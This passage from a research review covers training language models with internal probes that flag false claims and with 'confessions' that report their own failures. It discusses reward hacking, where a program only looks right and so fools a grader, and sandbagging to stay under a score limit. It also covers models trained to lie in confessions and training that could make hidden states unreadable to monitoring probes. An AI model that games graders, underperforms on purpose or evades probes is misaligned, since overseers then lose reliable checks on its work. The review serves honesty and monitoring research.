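Prasad and colleagues applied the idea to hallucinations. Gemma 3 12B wrote long factual answers while one probe located its claims and another flagged those that were probably false. The model then had to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections, and their scores formed part of the reward. All the probes were trained on judgements from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that could search the web.

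During training, the reward probes ran on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which processed the text written by the model being trained. The model being trained could therefore raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing its own hidden states.

Together, the monitor and the trained model reduced false claims by 58%. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place and 13 from successful retractions and corrections. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Much of this did not depend on the new training, since the original Gemma with the same monitor and inserted corrections reduced false claims by roughly 31%.

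The signal seems to have survived training, since the reward probes selected equally good corrections from the hidden states of the original model and the trained one. Without inserted corrections, the model made about 63 claims per answer both before and after training, so it had not simply become more cautious. The monitor caught only 56% of the trained model's false claims, and 85% of its flags were right.

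Gemini also graded the final results, so an error it makes consistently would have counted as a success in both training and testing. Prasad and colleagues checked examples by hand to reduce this risk. They acknowledge that longer training might still teach a model to satisfy the probes without becoming more accurate.

### Confessions

Joglekar, Chen, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its answer (*How confessions can keep language models honest*, 2025). The confession lists what the answer should have achieved, assesses whether it did and notes any uncertainties. A separate judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and this reward does not affect the reward for the answer.

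*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that training should reward a model more for admitting a failure than for denying it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a program that only looks right. Training then favours the deceptive program. A false denial in the model's confession might also fool the confession's judge half the time. But an admission can point to the exact fault, which is easy to verify, and honesty gets the higher average reward if the judge accepts admissions more than half the time.

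The argument depends on keeping the two rewards separate. Suppose the deceptive program has earned the model 1 point, and the judge gives a point to 90% of admissions and 50% of denials. The model's expected total is 1.9 points if it admits the fault and 1.5 if it denies it. If admitting the fault lost the model the first point, its expected total would be 0.9 for admitting and still 1.5 for denying.

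OpenAI tested this by training a model to write sentences of exact lengths, using a judge that was bad at counting words. As training went on, the judge became worse at recognising answers that broke the rules. The same judge scored the model's confessions, in which it reported whether it had followed the rules, yet these became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

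Joglekar and colleagues then ran twelve evaluations, covering problems such as hallucinations, broken instructions and an impossible programming task. In 11 of them, the model confessed at least half the time when it had misbehaved, according to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*. On average, it misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. The results for the five evaluations of hallucinations were:

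| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

(The published figures add up to 95.3%.) The model therefore confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but about 22% of its confessions were false alarms.

Most missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from errors the model had not detected. A confession can therefore reveal an error only if the model already has some signal of it.

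A small-scale reproduction with Qwen3-8B supports the same conclusion. The model had to write sentences of set lengths and then report whether it had succeeded. Its confessions became more honest over 100 training steps, although it still rarely got the lengths right. Telling models to count every word before confessing removed most of the incorrect confessions, so many seem to have come from not checking. The confessions also stayed honest when the prompt pressured the model to look successful, but honesty fell to about 3% when the prompt ordered it to claim full compliance.

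It is less clear that OpenAI's training made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without it, and a review of its mistaken confessions found no deliberate omissions before or after training. The training may instead have made the confessions more thorough. Barak and colleagues report that after training, the model more often stated outright that it had failed at an objective, where before it had expressed uncertainty. However, the results got worse in an evaluation of sandbagging. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not admit doing so to stay below a score limit.

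A better test of honesty would start with a model that lies in its confessions. Researchers at Anthropic trained models to report honestly in ordinary conversation, and the average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52% across five new settings, three of which used models trained to lie. Training the models to use a separate channel reserved for honest answers did not improve the rate further. OpenAI's experiment with the weak judge is some evidence that a separate channel can work, but it didn't include a comparison run without confession training, so the confessions might have been just as accurate without it.

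### Training on a signal or keeping it as a check

A developer who trains on a failure signal may lose an independent check on the result. If training targets only behaviour, the developer can still examine hidden states for signs that the improvement is superficial. A reassuring probe result is weaker evidence when training also targets the hidden states, because training may have changed what the probe reads.

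*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* takes this concern seriously but argues that researchers should explore such training. All training relies on imperfect measures of what developers want, and some goals, such as getting a model to act for the right reasons, may be easier to specify from hidden states than from behaviour. The post also questions how much developers would lose, since lie detectors are not yet reliable.

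The risk probably depends on how developers use the probe. After training against a frozen probe, they may be able to fit a new one, as Wehner and Fritz did. According to the post, repeatedly refitting the probe during training would probably do more damage, because it would push the model to make its hidden states unreadable to any probe of that kind. Nobody yet knows how large this effect would be.

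Developers can also train with probes and keep a different measure for checking. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini to grade every correction in the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, compared with $3,800 for the probes. At that price, having Gemini grade a random 1% of them as a check would have cost about $3,400.
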